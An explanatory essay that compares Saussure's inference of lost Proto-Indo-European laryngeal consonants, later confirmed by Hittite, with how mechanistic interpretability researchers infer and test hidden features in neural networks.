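# Laryngeal theory as a precedent for inferring hidden structure in neural networks

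## What is laryngeal theory, and why compare it with research on neural networks?

Laryngeal theory is the hypothesis in historical linguistics that Proto-Indo-European (PIE), the unwritten ancestor of Greek, Latin, Sanskrit, English, Hittite and their relatives, had a set of consonants that nearly all of its descendants lost. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure laid its foundations in a book on the PIE vowels, dated 1879. None of the Indo-European languages then known had kept the sounds as consonants, so Saussure inferred them from their effects on vowels. In 1927, the Polish linguist Jerzy Kuryłowicz recognised a descendant of one of them in Hittite, an ancient language of Anatolia that scholars had only recently learned to read. Most linguists now count three such consonants, write them h₁, h₂ and h₃, and call them laryngeals, although their pronunciation is uncertain.

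Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the computations inside trained neural networks, face a problem that looks similar. They often propose internal structure that they cannot read directly from the network, then look for evidence that it exists. Whether the history of laryngeal theory can teach them anything depends on how closely their reasoning resembles Saussure's.

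### Reconstructing an unwritten language

A language family is a group of languages that grew out of one earlier language. As Morpurgo Davies recounts in *Saussure and Indo-European linguistics*, the German scholar Franz Bopp published a book in 1816 that in effect demonstrated such an origin for Sanskrit, Greek, Latin and Gothic. The ancestor left no texts, so everything linguists know about it comes from its descendants, and above all from cognates, which are words in different languages that descend from the same ancestral word. Latin *sequitur*, Greek *hepetai* and Sanskrit *sacate* all mean "follows" and go back to one root, but where Latin has *qu*, Greek has *p* and Sanskrit has *c*, pronounced like English *ch*. If the ancestor had a sound like *kw* there, all three are reflexes of it. A reflex is what an older sound has become in a later language. At the start of the word, Latin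 and Sanskrit both have *s*, so the Greek *h* is probably the later sound. In the root meaning "carry" (Sanskrit *bhar-*, Greek *pher-*, Latin *fer-*), the Sanskrit consonant looks closest to the original. Since no one language kept the older sound every time, nineteenth-century linguists concluded that the ancestor was not any of the languages they could read.

The comparative method applies this reasoning to a whole vocabulary. A linguist lines up cognates, identifies the sound correspondences that recur, and posits an ancestral sound for each, along with the changes that produced the sound found in each language. Recurrence matters because a single resemblance can be an accident. Latin *tū* and English *thou* prove little by themselves, but Latin *trēs* and English *three* show the same correspondence between *t* and *th*, and every further pair makes chance a less plausible explanation.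 Linguists put an asterisk before a reconstructed form to show that no text contains it.

The method assumes that sound change is regular, meaning that when speakers change one sound into another, they do so in every word where it occurs in the same phonetic context. In the 1870s the neogrammarians, a group of young scholars at Leipzig, made this a principle and held that sound laws had no exceptions. They attributed many apparent exceptions to analogy, in which speakers remodel one form on another. Regularity makes a lost sound worth positing because a sound that changed by rule should have left traces wherever it occurred, and linguists can look for them. Analogy is the method's weak point because, although it certainly happens, it can also be used to explain away almost any form that doesn't fit, so each appeal to it needs its own support.

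Linguists can also reconstruct earlier forms using evidence from a single language, a method called internal reconstruction. Morpurgo Davies gives an easy example from Latin. The noun *orator*, "speaker", has the accusative *oratōrem*, which is the same stem with *-em* added. By the same pattern, *honōs*, "honour", should have the accusative *honōsem*, but the classical form is *honōrem*. If the accusative was once *\*honōsem* and *s* between vowels later became *r*, then the noun was originally as regular as *orator*, and the sound change made it irregular. The *s* in *honōs* did not change because it was at the end of the word. Linguists can document the same change across Latin, and the related adjective *honestus* kept its *s* because a consonant follows it. Internal reconstruction depends on such irregularities, but speakers tend to remove them, and later speakers of Latin made a new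 nominative, *honor*, to match *honōrem*. If they had done so before anyone wrote Latin down, the noun's own forms would have given linguists no reason to posit *\*honōsem*.

Saussure used the two methods together. He studied ablaut, the regular change or loss of a root's vowel between related word forms, as in English *sing, sang, sung*, using evidence from several languages. *A Reader in Nineteenth Century Historical Indo-European Linguistics* describes the result as internal reconstruction applied to PIE; that is, Saussure was looking for irregularities within a language that was already a reconstruction.

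### The numbers inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes along the way, and they change with the input. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy layer of three neurons that receives the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product:

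(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

The other two neurons do the same with their own weights. The layer then replaces any negative result with zero. Its output, rounded, is the list (0.67, 1.57, 0).

Large language models perform this kind of arithmetic at a much larger scale. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, a list of activations called the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each earlier block contributed to it.

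Researchers most want to find features in these lists. A feature is a property of the input that a network supposedly represents, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. They do not expect one neuron per property, partly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the broader idea that concepts such as gender, tense or sentiment correspond to directions or small subspaces the linear representation hypothesis. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reports a large body of evidence for this hypothesis, which makes it a well-supported working assumption, but this does not imply that every interesting property has its own direction.

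The toy layer can show what reading out a direction involves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a researcher suspects the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) of tracking whether a sentence is in German. For the activations above, the dot product is

(0.6 × 0.67) + (0.8 × 1.57) + (0 × 0) ≈ 1.66

Another sentence produces the activations (0.90, 0.20, 1.40) and scores 0.70. If German sentences nearly always score above 1.2 and other sentences below it, the direction separates the two groups. Researchers usually find such a direction by training a probe, a small model that learns from labelled examples which mixture of activations best predicts the property.

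A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a network, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour.

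Researchers test whether the network uses the direction by intervening. In the toy case, they could add the direction once to the activations, which changes (0.67, 1.57, 0) to (1.27, 2.37, 0) and raises the score from 1.66 to 2.66, and then let the remaining layers run. A shift towards German in the output would be evidence that later layers respond to this direction. It would not establish what the direction's role is, since several explanations could fit the same shift. Interventions also have side effects. Hu and colleagues point to work in which researchers disabled attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, and later parts of the network partly compensated. An experimenter who saw only a small change in the output could easily conclude that the disabled heads had done little.

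### What exactly is the comparison?

The inference has three parts: a regularity in the visible evidence, a hidden cause that would produce it, and a later check against evidence that was not used to form the hypothesis. In laryngeal theory, the regularity was a pattern of vowel alternations in languages such as Greek and Sanskrit, and the hidden cause was a set of lost sounds that had altered neighbouring vowels. The check came from Hittite, which nobody could read in 1879, so Saussure cannot have fitted his proposal to it. The title of Kuryłowicz's paper, which Szwedek lists in *Select bibliography of Jerzy Kuryłowicz's writings*, pairs the Indo-European vowel ə with the Hittite consonant ḫ. Other linguists reconstructed ə in some of the places where Saussure had put a lost sound.

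In a network, the regularity might be that certain activations rise whenever a text is in German, or that the network keeps making the same kind of error. The proposed cause is a feature or a larger internal mechanism. Researchers might check the proposal by intervening on the network, or by testing a prediction about inputs unlike those that suggested the idea.

But PIE is lost, whereas anyone with access to a network's weights can read every number in it and still not know what the numbers mean. Linguists therefore have to confirm that something once existed. In the toy layer, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) exists as a matter of arithmetic, as does every other direction, so researchers have to confirm that this one, described as "German", corresponds to something the network uses.

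Independent tests are also harder to get with neural networks. Saussure had no influence over what Hittite scribes wrote three thousand years before him, but an interpretability researcher usually designs both the hypothesis and the test, and runs the test on the same network. Hu and colleagues note that activation patching, a common method that replaces activations from one run with those from another, can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input and measure success. A new experiment on a network is a separate check only to the extent that its result could have contradicted the hypothesis.

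A search found no published work that develops the comparison between laryngeal theory and interpretability, so the following sections test whether it holds. The closest is an essay, *On the Role of Proto-Languages*, whose author admits to a "very vague" understanding of the theory and does not discuss neural networks. The essay treats a proto-language as a compression of its family, in which one starting point and a list of sound changes replace many separate facts about the daughter languages. On that view, Saussure found a way to compress PIE further, and the shorter description predicted something about a language he had never seen. This account is useful, but compression supplies only the first two parts of the inference, and Hittite was still needed to test the description.

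Interpretability researchers generally look for precedents outside historical linguistics. Many draw inspiration from neuroscience, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, and Hu and colleagues' paper also takes its historical lessons from that field. Neuroscience is a natural choice because brains and networks both compute, and experimenters can intervene in both. But neuroscientists can examine a living brain, while historical linguists face the more extreme case of reconstructing a language that is permanently lost.

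### A lost language and an open network

No speakers of PIE survive, so linguists cannot ask one for another verb form. New evidence arrives unpredictably, when somebody digs up or deciphers a text. It is also somewhat unclear what the reconstructed language represents. *On the Role of Proto-Languages* quotes the linguist James Clackson, who compares reconstructed PIE to a constellation. The stars seem to form a flat picture although they lie at very different distances, and reconstructed forms listed together in a handbook may likewise belong to different periods.

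The interpretability researcher Chris Olah described nearly the opposite situation in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record, without noise, how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, and they can return to the same neurons later. They can inspect all the connections and their strengths, switch off a neuron or set it to any value, and share the identical network with colleagues. All this requires access to the network's weights, which companies often keep private.

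An interpreter with full access to a neural network's weights can describe the numbers correctly and still be wrong about what they mean. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, every weight of small image-classifying networks as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, and no way to run the networks. Claude did well on local arithmetic. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it found the pattern of weights that separates the outputs for vehicles from the outputs for animals. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs. Claude still found the four that belonged together, but it named the classes as if they were in their usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for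 one trained on animal photographs. Most of these results come from single runs on one model, so they do not set a limit on what language models can do.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got better results with networks that play simple video games. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the right game for all 12 networks from the weights alone. They did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were relying on how the weights were arranged. On three games the team had invented, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, including what each action did.

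Meaning is sometimes easier to recover. Goworek and colleagues also examined a network for the game Breakout. Astra had written its weights directly, without any training, and left all but about 4% of them at zero. Working independently, two language models used the weights and the game's source code to translate the network into ordinary programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Their explanations also matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network: two units follow the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. A network produced by ordinary training has no such design to compare with, and nearly all of its weights are in use.

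## How did Saussure infer sounds that no known language preserved?

Saussure was a 21-year-old student at Leipzig when his *Mémoire on the Primitive System of Vowels in the Indo-European Languages* appeared in December 1878, with 1879 on the title page. The book is mainly about the vowel that scholars then called the Indo-European *a*. Sanskrit has *a* in many words where Greek and Latin have *e* or *o*, and linguists had long assumed that the Sanskrit vowel was original and that the European languages had later split it. By the late 1870s several of them, including Saussure, had come to think instead that PIE already had a separate *e* and *o*, which Sanskrit merged.

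Part of the evidence for this was a trace that a vowel distinction, later lost in Sanskrit, had left on neighbouring consonants. Béguelin, in *La méthode comparative et l'enseignement du Mémoire*, compares Sanskrit *ca*, "and", with *katara-*, "which of two". Both words have *a* after the first consonant, and in both that consonant goes back to a sound like *kw*, but it is now *c* in one and *k* in the other. The Greek relative of *katara-* is *poteros*, with an *o*. The difference makes sense if the vowel of *ca* was once *e*, because speakers often shift *k* towards *ch* before vowels made at the front of the mouth.

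### One rule for two groups of roots

Ordinary ablaut replaces an *e* with *o* or removes it. Greek has *leipō*, "I leave", *leloipa*, "I have left", and *elipon*, "I left", so the root appears as *leip-*, *loip-* and *lip-*. In the same way, *peithō*, "I persuade", has the past form *epithon*. When the *e* drops out of *peith-*, the *i* that followed it becomes the vowel of the syllable.

Saussure called the sounds that can do this "sonant coefficients". They were *i*, *u*, *r*, *l*, *m* and *n*. Like *i* and *u*, the other four can carry a syllable, as *l* does at the end of English *people*. Saussure found a case with *n* while he was still at school. Morpurgo Davies describes how he compared Greek *legometha* and *legontai*, "we say" and "they say", with *tetagmetha* and *tetakhatai*, "we are arrayed" and "they are arrayed". The endings of the two verbs match if *-atai* was once *-ntai*,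 with an *n* that had to carry a syllable after a consonant and later became *a*. Karl Brugmann, a young Leipzig scholar, published the general discovery in 1876, before Saussure had put anything in print.

Linguists also had to decide which form of a root was the basic one. The ancient Indian grammarians started from the short form and added *a*, so the Sanskrit root for "make" went from *kr-* to *kar-* to *kār-*. European scholars had followed them, but Saussure started from the form with *e*. He had noticed that roots without a sonant coefficient lose their vowel in the same grammatical forms as roots that have one. Greek *peuthetai*, "learns", has the past form *e-puth-omēn*, and *petetai*, "flies", has *e-pt-omēn*. It would be strange to derive *pet-* from a basic form *pt-*, and if *pt-* is *pet-* without its *e*, then *puth-* is probably *peuth-* without its *e*. The root also tends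 to lose its vowel when the accent falls on the ending, as in Sanskrit *s-más*, "we are", compared with *ás-mi*, "I am".

Some roots seemed to break this rule. Greek *histāmi*, "I make stand", has the related adjective *statos*, "standing", and *phāmi*, "I say", has the plural *phamen*, "we say". (These forms come from dialects that kept an old *ā*, which Attic Greek usually changed to *ē*.) The vowel in these roots shortens instead of disappearing, but it does so in the same forms where other roots lose their *e*. The verb "go", for instance, has *ei-mi* in the singular and *i-men* in the plural.

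Saussure treated *ā* as a combination of two sounds, the ordinary *e* and an unknown sonant coefficient that he wrote A. *Phāmi* then goes back to *\*pheA-mi*. Removing the *e*, as in any other root, leaves *\*phA-men*, where A has to act as the vowel and becomes a short *a* in Greek. The root "stand" works the same way, with *\*steA-* giving *stā-* and *\*stA-* giving *sta-*. Both groups of roots therefore lose *e*, and no special rule is needed to shorten long vowels. A few roots have a long *ō* instead, such as *didōmi*, "I give", with the adjective *dotos*, "given". For these Saussure proposed another element, O, which combined with *e* to make *ō* and became a short *o* without it.

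Anyone can write a long vowel as *e* plus something, so the idea needed consequences that linguists could check. Ordinary roots replace *e* with *o* in certain forms. If *ā* was originally *e* plus a sound *A*, roots with *ā* should have had *oA* in those forms, and this should have become some kind of long *o*. Greek has *phōnē*, "voice", next to *phāmi*, and *bōmos*, "raised platform", next to *bāma*, "step". Saussure asked how *ā* could have come to alternate with an *o*-sound if it had no *e* in it. He admitted that such examples were few and that Greek was almost the only language to preserve them.

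Saussure also checked his idea against Sanskrit, where the word for "standing" is *sthita-*, with an *i* where Greek *statos* and Latin *status* have *a*. He observed that this kind of *i* implies a long *ā* in the strong forms of the same root, here *sthā-*. Roots with an ordinary short vowel don't produce this *i*. For example, *tap-*, "heat", has the participle *tapta-*, which keeps its *a* because the word would be hard to pronounce without it. So the weak forms of the long-vowel roots contained something other than a shortened version of the usual vowel. Saussure also pointed out that PIE seemed to have no roots ending in a short *a*. That gap would be odd if *ā* were a simple vowel, but it makes sense if every final *ā* is a combination.

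### The same element in Sanskrit verbs

The other main argument comes from how Sanskrit forms the present tense. Indian grammarians sorted verbs into classes by their present stems. In the seventh class, the root *bhid-*, "split", has the present *bhinadmi*, "I split", with the syllable *na* inserted before the last sound of the root (*bhi-na-d-mi*). Linguists call such an insertion an infix. The ninth class looks quite different. The root *pū-*, "purify", has the present *punāmi*, in which *nā* has a long vowel and seems to come after the root.

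Saussure derived the seventh class by a simple procedure. He took the full root, removed its *e*, and inserted *ne* between the last two sounds of what remained:

\*bheid- → \*bhid- → \*bhi-ne-d-

The regular Sanskrit change of *e* to *a* then gives *bhinad-*. To find the root behind *punā-*, he treated the problem as a proportion with one unknown:

bhinad- : \*bheid- = punā- : x

Saussure had already analysed *ā* as *e* + A in the first argument. The present stem is therefore *\*pu-ne-A-*, and undoing the procedure gives x = *\*peuA-*. On this analysis, *punāmi* has the same infix as *bhinadmi*, in the same position, and A is the last sound of the root, as *d* is in *bhinadmi*.

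If so, A should appear in other forms of the verb, including those without the infix. The infinitive of *punāmi* is *pavitum*, "to purify", with an *i* between the root and the ending *-tum*. Grammarians regarded this *i* as a linking vowel that eased pronunciation, but Saussure took it to be the end of the root, and the same *i* as in *sthita-*. He listed 21 verbs with ninth-class presents that have the *i* in forms such as the infinitive, and three that lack it or have it only in some forms. He could also explain the long vowel of the participle *pūta-*, "purified", by supposing that *\*puA-* had become *pū-*.

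The analysis also predicts that seventh-class verbs should have no *i* in their infinitives, because roots like *\*bheid-* end in an ordinary consonant. Saussure listed ten Sanskrit verbs that fit, including *bhettum*, "to split", and *yoktum*, "to join", but about as many others have the *i* in at least some of the relevant forms. He attributed these exceptions to analogy, noting that many of them would otherwise have had awkward clusters of consonants. In support, he pointed out that their participles lack the *i* that ninth-class participles generally have. This is a better defence than a bare appeal to analogy, but the prediction is still less impressive than the evidence from the ninth class.

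The table sets out both arguments.

| Form | Ordinary root | Long-vowel root or ninth-class verb | Same form with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, with *e* | *peith-ō*, "I persuade" | *hi-stā-mi*, "I make stand" | *\*-steA-mi* |
| Greek, *e* dropped | *e-pith-on*, "I persuaded" | *sta-tos*, "standing" | *\*stA-tos* |
| Greek, *e* replaced by *o* | *pe-poith-a*, "I trust" | *phō-nē*, "voice" | *\*phoA-* |
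| Sanskrit infinitive | *bhet-tum*, "to split" | *pavi-tum*, "to purify" | *\*peuA-* |
| Sanskrit present | *bhi-na-d-mi*, "I split" | *pu-nā-mi*, "I purify" | *\*pu-ne-A-mi* |

Both arguments assume that roots are built around *e* and lose it in their weak forms, so they are not completely independent. But they start from different irregularities, one in the length of a Greek vowel and the other in the structure of a Sanskrit verb. Someone who had never compared *histāmi* with *statos* would still have had a reason to look for a missing sound at the end of the root of *punāmi*. Both arguments also lead to an element with the same Sanskrit reflex.

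The result extends to a third class of Sanskrit verbs. Winfred Lehmann's *Proto-Indo-European Phonology* (1952) lists *śṛṇoti*, "hears", from the fifth class, alongside the other two. Its root ends in *u*, and the infix comes just before the *u*. On this analysis, the three classes were once a single class whose roots differed only in their last sound. Saussure saw the connection, but warned that speakers seemed to have added *-neu-* to some fifth-class verbs as a ready-made ending.

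### What exactly did he claim?

Saussure defined A and O, which he called sonant coefficients, by their role in the system. They could appear alone only in the reduced form of a root, and in the full form they had to follow *e*, with which they combined to make the long vowels. He did not try to describe how speakers had pronounced them. Jonsson (1978), in *The Laryngeal Theory*, calls them "algebraically" decided entities, and Béguelin likewise stresses that Saussure left their phonetic content undetermined. According to Béguelin, only the regularity of the alternations justifies positing the coefficients, which makes their discovery almost a by-product of a study of grammar.

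It is uncertain whether Saussure thought of A and O as vowels. Morpurgo Davies leaves the question open, but Jonsson thinks a vowel is the most natural reading, because Saussure recognised A and O only after *e* or in weak forms where they come out as vowels. Saussure also described the source of the Sanskrit *i* in *sthita-* as a kind of mute *e* that had developed from them. He was vague about when *eA* had become *ā*, and thought it might have happened at different times in different words. He therefore defined A largely by where it had stood in a word, and gave almost no indication of how it would sound in a language that had kept it.

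### From two elements to three consonants

The weakest part of the original proposal concerned long *ē*. Greek *tithēmi*, "I put", and the adjective *thetos*, "placed", follow the same pattern as *histāmi* and *statos* or *didōmi* and *dotos*. This suggests that *ē* was *e* plus an element that became *e* when it stood alone. Saussure considered this analysis but decided against it, because he thought the extra element would have to be *e* itself, and it seemed absurd to add the system's central vowel to itself. He also noticed that other languages tended to have *a* in the short forms, as in Latin *satus*, "sown", beside *sēmen*, "seed", and that *ē* and *ā* sometimes corresponded to each other across languages.

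He therefore suggested that *ē* also came from *e* + A. He could not say when the combination had produced *ē* and when *ā*, and he appealed to unknown influences, such as a slight difference of accent. This was an uncomfortable gap by neogrammarian standards. Saussure argued that it did not break the principle of regular sound change, because two vowels may contract under conditions that nobody can now recover. That may be true, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove.

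The Danish linguist Hermann Møller removed the difficulty in 1880 by adding a third element, E. In his analysis, *ē* was *e* + E, *ā* was *e* + A and *ō* was *e* + O, which correspond to the modern h₁, h₂ and h₃. Adding another unknown sound was justified because it removed an unexplained split. Møller also argued that the elements affected a vowel that followed them, which helped explain verbs such as Greek *agō*, "I lead", whose *a* never alternates with *e*. Saussure generally had to explain such a vowel as an A left over from a weak form whose strong counterpart had disappeared. If A could turn a following *e* into *a*, *agō* could come from *\*Aeg-*, with the same basic vowel as any other root.

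Møller also made the elements consonants, but for a poor reason. He believed that the Indo-European and Semitic languages had a common ancestor. Semitic languages such as Arabic have several consonants made in the throat, and he identified the lost PIE elements with these, hence the name "laryngeal". *Proto-Indo-European Phonology* notes that this let him cite older forms containing the sounds, but that these forms were also reconstructions, so remote from the attested Indo-European words that the connections seemed nebulous. Linguists generally did not accept that the two families were related, but most who now accept laryngeals agree with Møller that they were consonants.

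Better reasons to think the lost sounds were consonants came from inside Indo-European. In 1893 another Dane, Holger Pedersen, pointed to Sanskrit sets such as *krīṇāmi*, "I buy", *krīṇīmaḥ*, "we buy", and *krīṇanti*, "they buy". The verb has *ā* in the strong form, *ī* before an ending that begins with a consonant, and nothing before one that begins with a vowel. The noun for "path" has a similar pattern, with *panthāḥ*, *pathibhyaḥ* and *pathaḥ*. A consonant that disappeared before vowels would explain this, but so would a weak vowel, since vowels often drop before other vowels. Saussure seems to have changed his mind around this time. In 1892 he explained some Sanskrit aspirated consonants, such as *th*, as coming from an ordinary consonant followed by A and a vowel, which Jonsson takes as a sign that he now regarded A as a consonant.

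The French linguist Albert Cuny made the fullest case for a consonant in 1912. Jonsson, who lists his arguments, says that probably all later supporters of the theory have considered them the most important evidence. One concerns words such as Sanskrit *pūrta-*, "filled", which Saussure had derived from *\*prA-to-*. The *ūr* is the Sanskrit outcome of a long *r* that carried a syllable, but *r* carries a syllable only when it has no vowel next to it. If A had been a vowel, it would have carried the syllable itself and left *r* as an ordinary consonant. If A was a consonant, *r* had to carry the syllable because it stood between two consonants, and it became long when A disappeared.

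Saussure had seen the same problem. He expected the root *śrā-* to have the participle *\*śrita-*, like *sthita-*, but the actual form was *śīrta-*. He suggested that A had weakened to a very faint vowel, which the preceding *r* had absorbed. Cuny's explanation is simpler because it needs no such absorption, and it also addresses a question about the sound that Saussure had left open.

Cuny also pointed out that treating the lost sound as a consonant makes the seventh and ninth classes of Sanskrit verbs completely parallel. The infix stands before a consonant in *bhi-na-d-mi*, and it would also do so in *\*pu-ne-A-mi*. Finally, he compared pairs of roots with similar meanings. Latin *mētior*, "I measure", has the root *mē-*, and Gothic *mitan*, "to measure", has a root *med-*. If *mē-* was originally *\*meE-*, both roots have the shape consonant, *e*, consonant. The same holds for two roots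 meaning "weave", *\*weA-* and *\*webh-*. Such pairs are suggestive at best, because short roots can easily resemble each other by accident. Cuny, like Møller, believed in a link with Semitic, but none of these arguments depends on it.

### Why were most linguists unconvinced?

The first reactions to the *Mémoire* were mixed. Louis Havet, a professor of Latin in Paris, had agreed to write a short notice but filled a page of the *Tribune de Genève*, and predicted that the book would renew part of the field. Béguelin reports that Hermann Osthoff, a leading neogrammarian, called the hypothesis of the coefficients a "radical error". Osthoff also scorned Møller for defending Saussure. Other scholars said little about the book or used its results without acknowledgement, although Morpurgo Davies thinks later accounts may have exaggerated both the silence and the hostility.

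The *Mémoire* also contained several ideas that readers could accept or reject separately. Bergounioux (2022), in *Le Mémoire de Saussure*, credits it with a new definition of the root, an account of how ablaut works, and the discovery of the laryngeals. A linguist could agree that roots had a basic *e* and lost it in weak forms, but still see no need for A and O. Much of the resistance was to positing A and O. According to Morpurgo Davies, contemporaries found the conclusions "all too mathematical and too abstract" to be fully convincing. The book was also hard to follow because it built on articles that were often only a year or two old. In 1898 Wilhelm Streitberg, a younger neogrammarian, wrote to Brugmann that he regretted having taken so long to understand it.

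The evidence was also ambiguous, because the lost elements had left reflexes that looked just like those of other sounds. The *a* of *statos* comes from A, but the *a* of *tetakhatai* comes from *n*. *Proto-Indo-European Phonology* gives a similar example with long vowels, in which the *ō* of Greek *dōron*, "gift", results from a lost laryngeal, while the *ō* of *phōr*, "thief", arose when a short vowel lengthened for another reason. No single word was enough to show that A had existed, so the case rested entirely on patterns across many words, and a reader had to accept a good deal of reconstruction before seeing them.

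Most linguists instead treated *ā*, *ē* and *ō* as simple vowels in PIE, and supposed that all three could weaken to a short, indistinct vowel, which they wrote ə. This account needs a second kind of weakening alongside the loss of *e*, but that is plausible, since speakers of many languages reduce vowels in unaccented syllables. For *histāmi* and *statos* alone, the two accounts do about equally well, because Saussure's has fewer rules but requires sounds of unknown pronunciation.

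The Sanskrit verbs deserved more weight as evidence. A linguist who rejected A could call *nā* a suffix in *punāmi* and *i* a linking vowel in *pavitum*, but would have had no reason to expect both in the same verbs. Saussure had found both in 21 verbs. His hypothesis connected two facts that grammarians had treated separately, and an opponent needed another explanation for the connection.

However, Saussure's own book contained evidence that critics could use against him. Besides the problem with *ē*, he reported that A usually became *i* at the end of a Sanskrit root but often *a* in the middle, and he could only guess why. He also conceded that A did not behave exactly like the other sonant coefficients. For example, another coefficient could follow A within a root but could not follow *i* or *u*. He listed several words that contradicted his rules, including the PIE word for "sweet",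 which had a long *ā* where he expected a weak form, and said that they might be the result of analogy within PIE. He had no independent evidence for this analogy, unlike the one he proposed for the seventh-class verbs.

The system's elegance was not strong evidence for it either. At fourteen Saussure had written an essay that tried to reduce the vocabulary of Greek, Latin and German to about fifteen roots, each made of two consonants with an *a* between them. He treated *p*, *m* and *v* as interchangeable because speakers make all three with the lips, and he was almost as loose with meanings, so one root could cover Latin *culpa*, "fault", and German *Helm*, "helmet". Béguelin observes that a method this powerful could not capture anything reliable about the languages. In the *Mémoire* Saussure again tried to give all roots one structure, but his rules were much stricter because a proposed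 form had to account for particular vowels in particular grammatical positions.

Given the evidence available in 1879, it was reasonable to doubt that A and O had ever been sounds, but less reasonable to dismiss the parallel between the two groups of roots. Antoine Meillet, who had been Saussure's student, took a middle position in 1903. He accepted that the relation between a long vowel and ə seemed analogous to the relation between *ei* and *i*, which kept Saussure's central insight but left open what the missing element was. Osthoff's verdict of "radical error" was much stronger, and he would have needed a better explanation of the Sanskrit verbs to support it.

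Doubt became harder to justify after 1912, because Cuny had shown that a consonant explained forms that were awkward to explain with Saussure's weak vowel, but few linguists pursued the idea. Møller, Pedersen and Cuny were all associated with the Semitic hypothesis, at least for a time, and linguists who rejected that hypothesis could easily have rejected their work on PIE too. Nor had anyone identified a language in which the consonant survived until Kuryłowicz turned to Hittite in 1927.

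## What did Hittite confirm, and what did it leave unconfirmed?

Hittite was the main language of a kingdom that ruled much of what is now Turkey in the second millennium BC. Archaeologists began excavating its capital, near Boğazköy, in 1906 and recovered tens of thousands of clay tablets from the state archives. The scribes had written in cuneiform, whose wedge-shaped signs mostly stand for syllables. Scholars could already read these signs in Akkadian, the language of Babylonia and Assyria, so they could sound out a Hittite text without understanding it.

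Bedřich Hrozný, a Czech scholar of ancient Near Eastern languages, published his analysis of Hittite in 1917. Jasanoff, in *The Impact of Hittite and Tocharian*, lists some features that identified it as Indo-European. Many nouns had a nominative in *-š* and an accusative in *-n*, much like the *-s* and *-n* of Greek. The word for "water" was *wātar*, but "of water" was *wetenaš*, with *n* in place of *r*. Other Indo-European languages have traces of the same alternation, such as the *r* in English *water* and the *n* in Gothic *watins*, "of water". Languages often borrow words but rarely irregularities like this, so it was good evidence of common descent.

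Hittite belonged to Anatolian, a previously unknown branch of the Indo-European family that also includes Luwian, Palaic and Lycian. Some of the Hittite tablets date from before 1500 BC, which makes them the earliest surviving records of any Indo-European language. The sound system was simpler than one might expect at that date (*a* and *o* had merged, for example), and linguists could trace almost all of it to PIE as described in Karl Brugmann's standard handbook. The exception was the consonant ḫ. Scholars took its reading from Akkadian, where the letter stood for a sound that probably resembled the *ch* of Scottish *loch*, and did not choose it to suit Saussure's theory.

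### Kuryłowicz's comparisons

In 1927 Kuryłowicz proposed that ḫ was a reflex of Saussure's A, which linguists now write h₂. Jonsson notes that Cuny made the same connection that year. Linguists could look for the lost sound in two places. If long *ā* came from *e* + A, Hittite might have a consonant after the vowel in words where Latin or Greek had *ā*. If Møller was right that A also turned a following *e* into *a*, Hittite might have a consonant at the start of words that began with *a* in related languages.

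Kuryłowicz found examples of both. The table gives four of them, with Jonsson's later opinion of whether the words are really related.

| Hittite | Latin | Expected from the theory | Found | Jonsson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ḫarkiš*, "white" | *argentum*, "silver" | A before the first vowel | ḫ before the first vowel | Convincing |
| *ḫant-*, "front" | *ante*, "in front of" | A before the first vowel | ḫ before the first vowel | Convincing |
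| *paḫš-*, "protect" | *pāscō*, "I pasture" | A after the vowel, as the source of its length | ḫ after the vowel | Probable |
| *newaḫḫ-*, "make new" | *renovāre*, "renew" | A at the end of the stem, as the source of *ā* | ḫḫ at the end of the stem | Attractive but uncertain |

*ḫant-* and *ante* have close meanings and their other sounds correspond, so only ḫ is left to explain. The pair also favours Møller's version of the theory over Saussure's, because Hittite has a consonant followed by a vowel where Saussure would generally have reconstructed A alone.

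*Paḫš-* is closer to Saussure's original argument because it has a consonant where he had split a long vowel in two. But Jonsson points out that there were two similar roots, *pā-* and *pō(i)-*, both with meanings like "feed" or "watch over". He thinks the Hittite verb fits *pō(i)-* better. If so, its ḫ corresponds to a long *ō* rather than the *ā* that Kuryłowicz needed. Jonsson is also cautious about *newaḫḫ-*, because it is the only verb with this suffix that has an exact counterpart in Latin, and Hittite speakers could have formed it independently.

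A better example of ḫ after a vowel is *paḫḫur*, "fire", which Kuryłowicz also cited. It is related to Greek *pūr* and English *fire*, and its final *r* alternates with *n* in the genitive *paḫḫuenaš*, as in the word for "water". Jonsson rates this comparison as convincing too.

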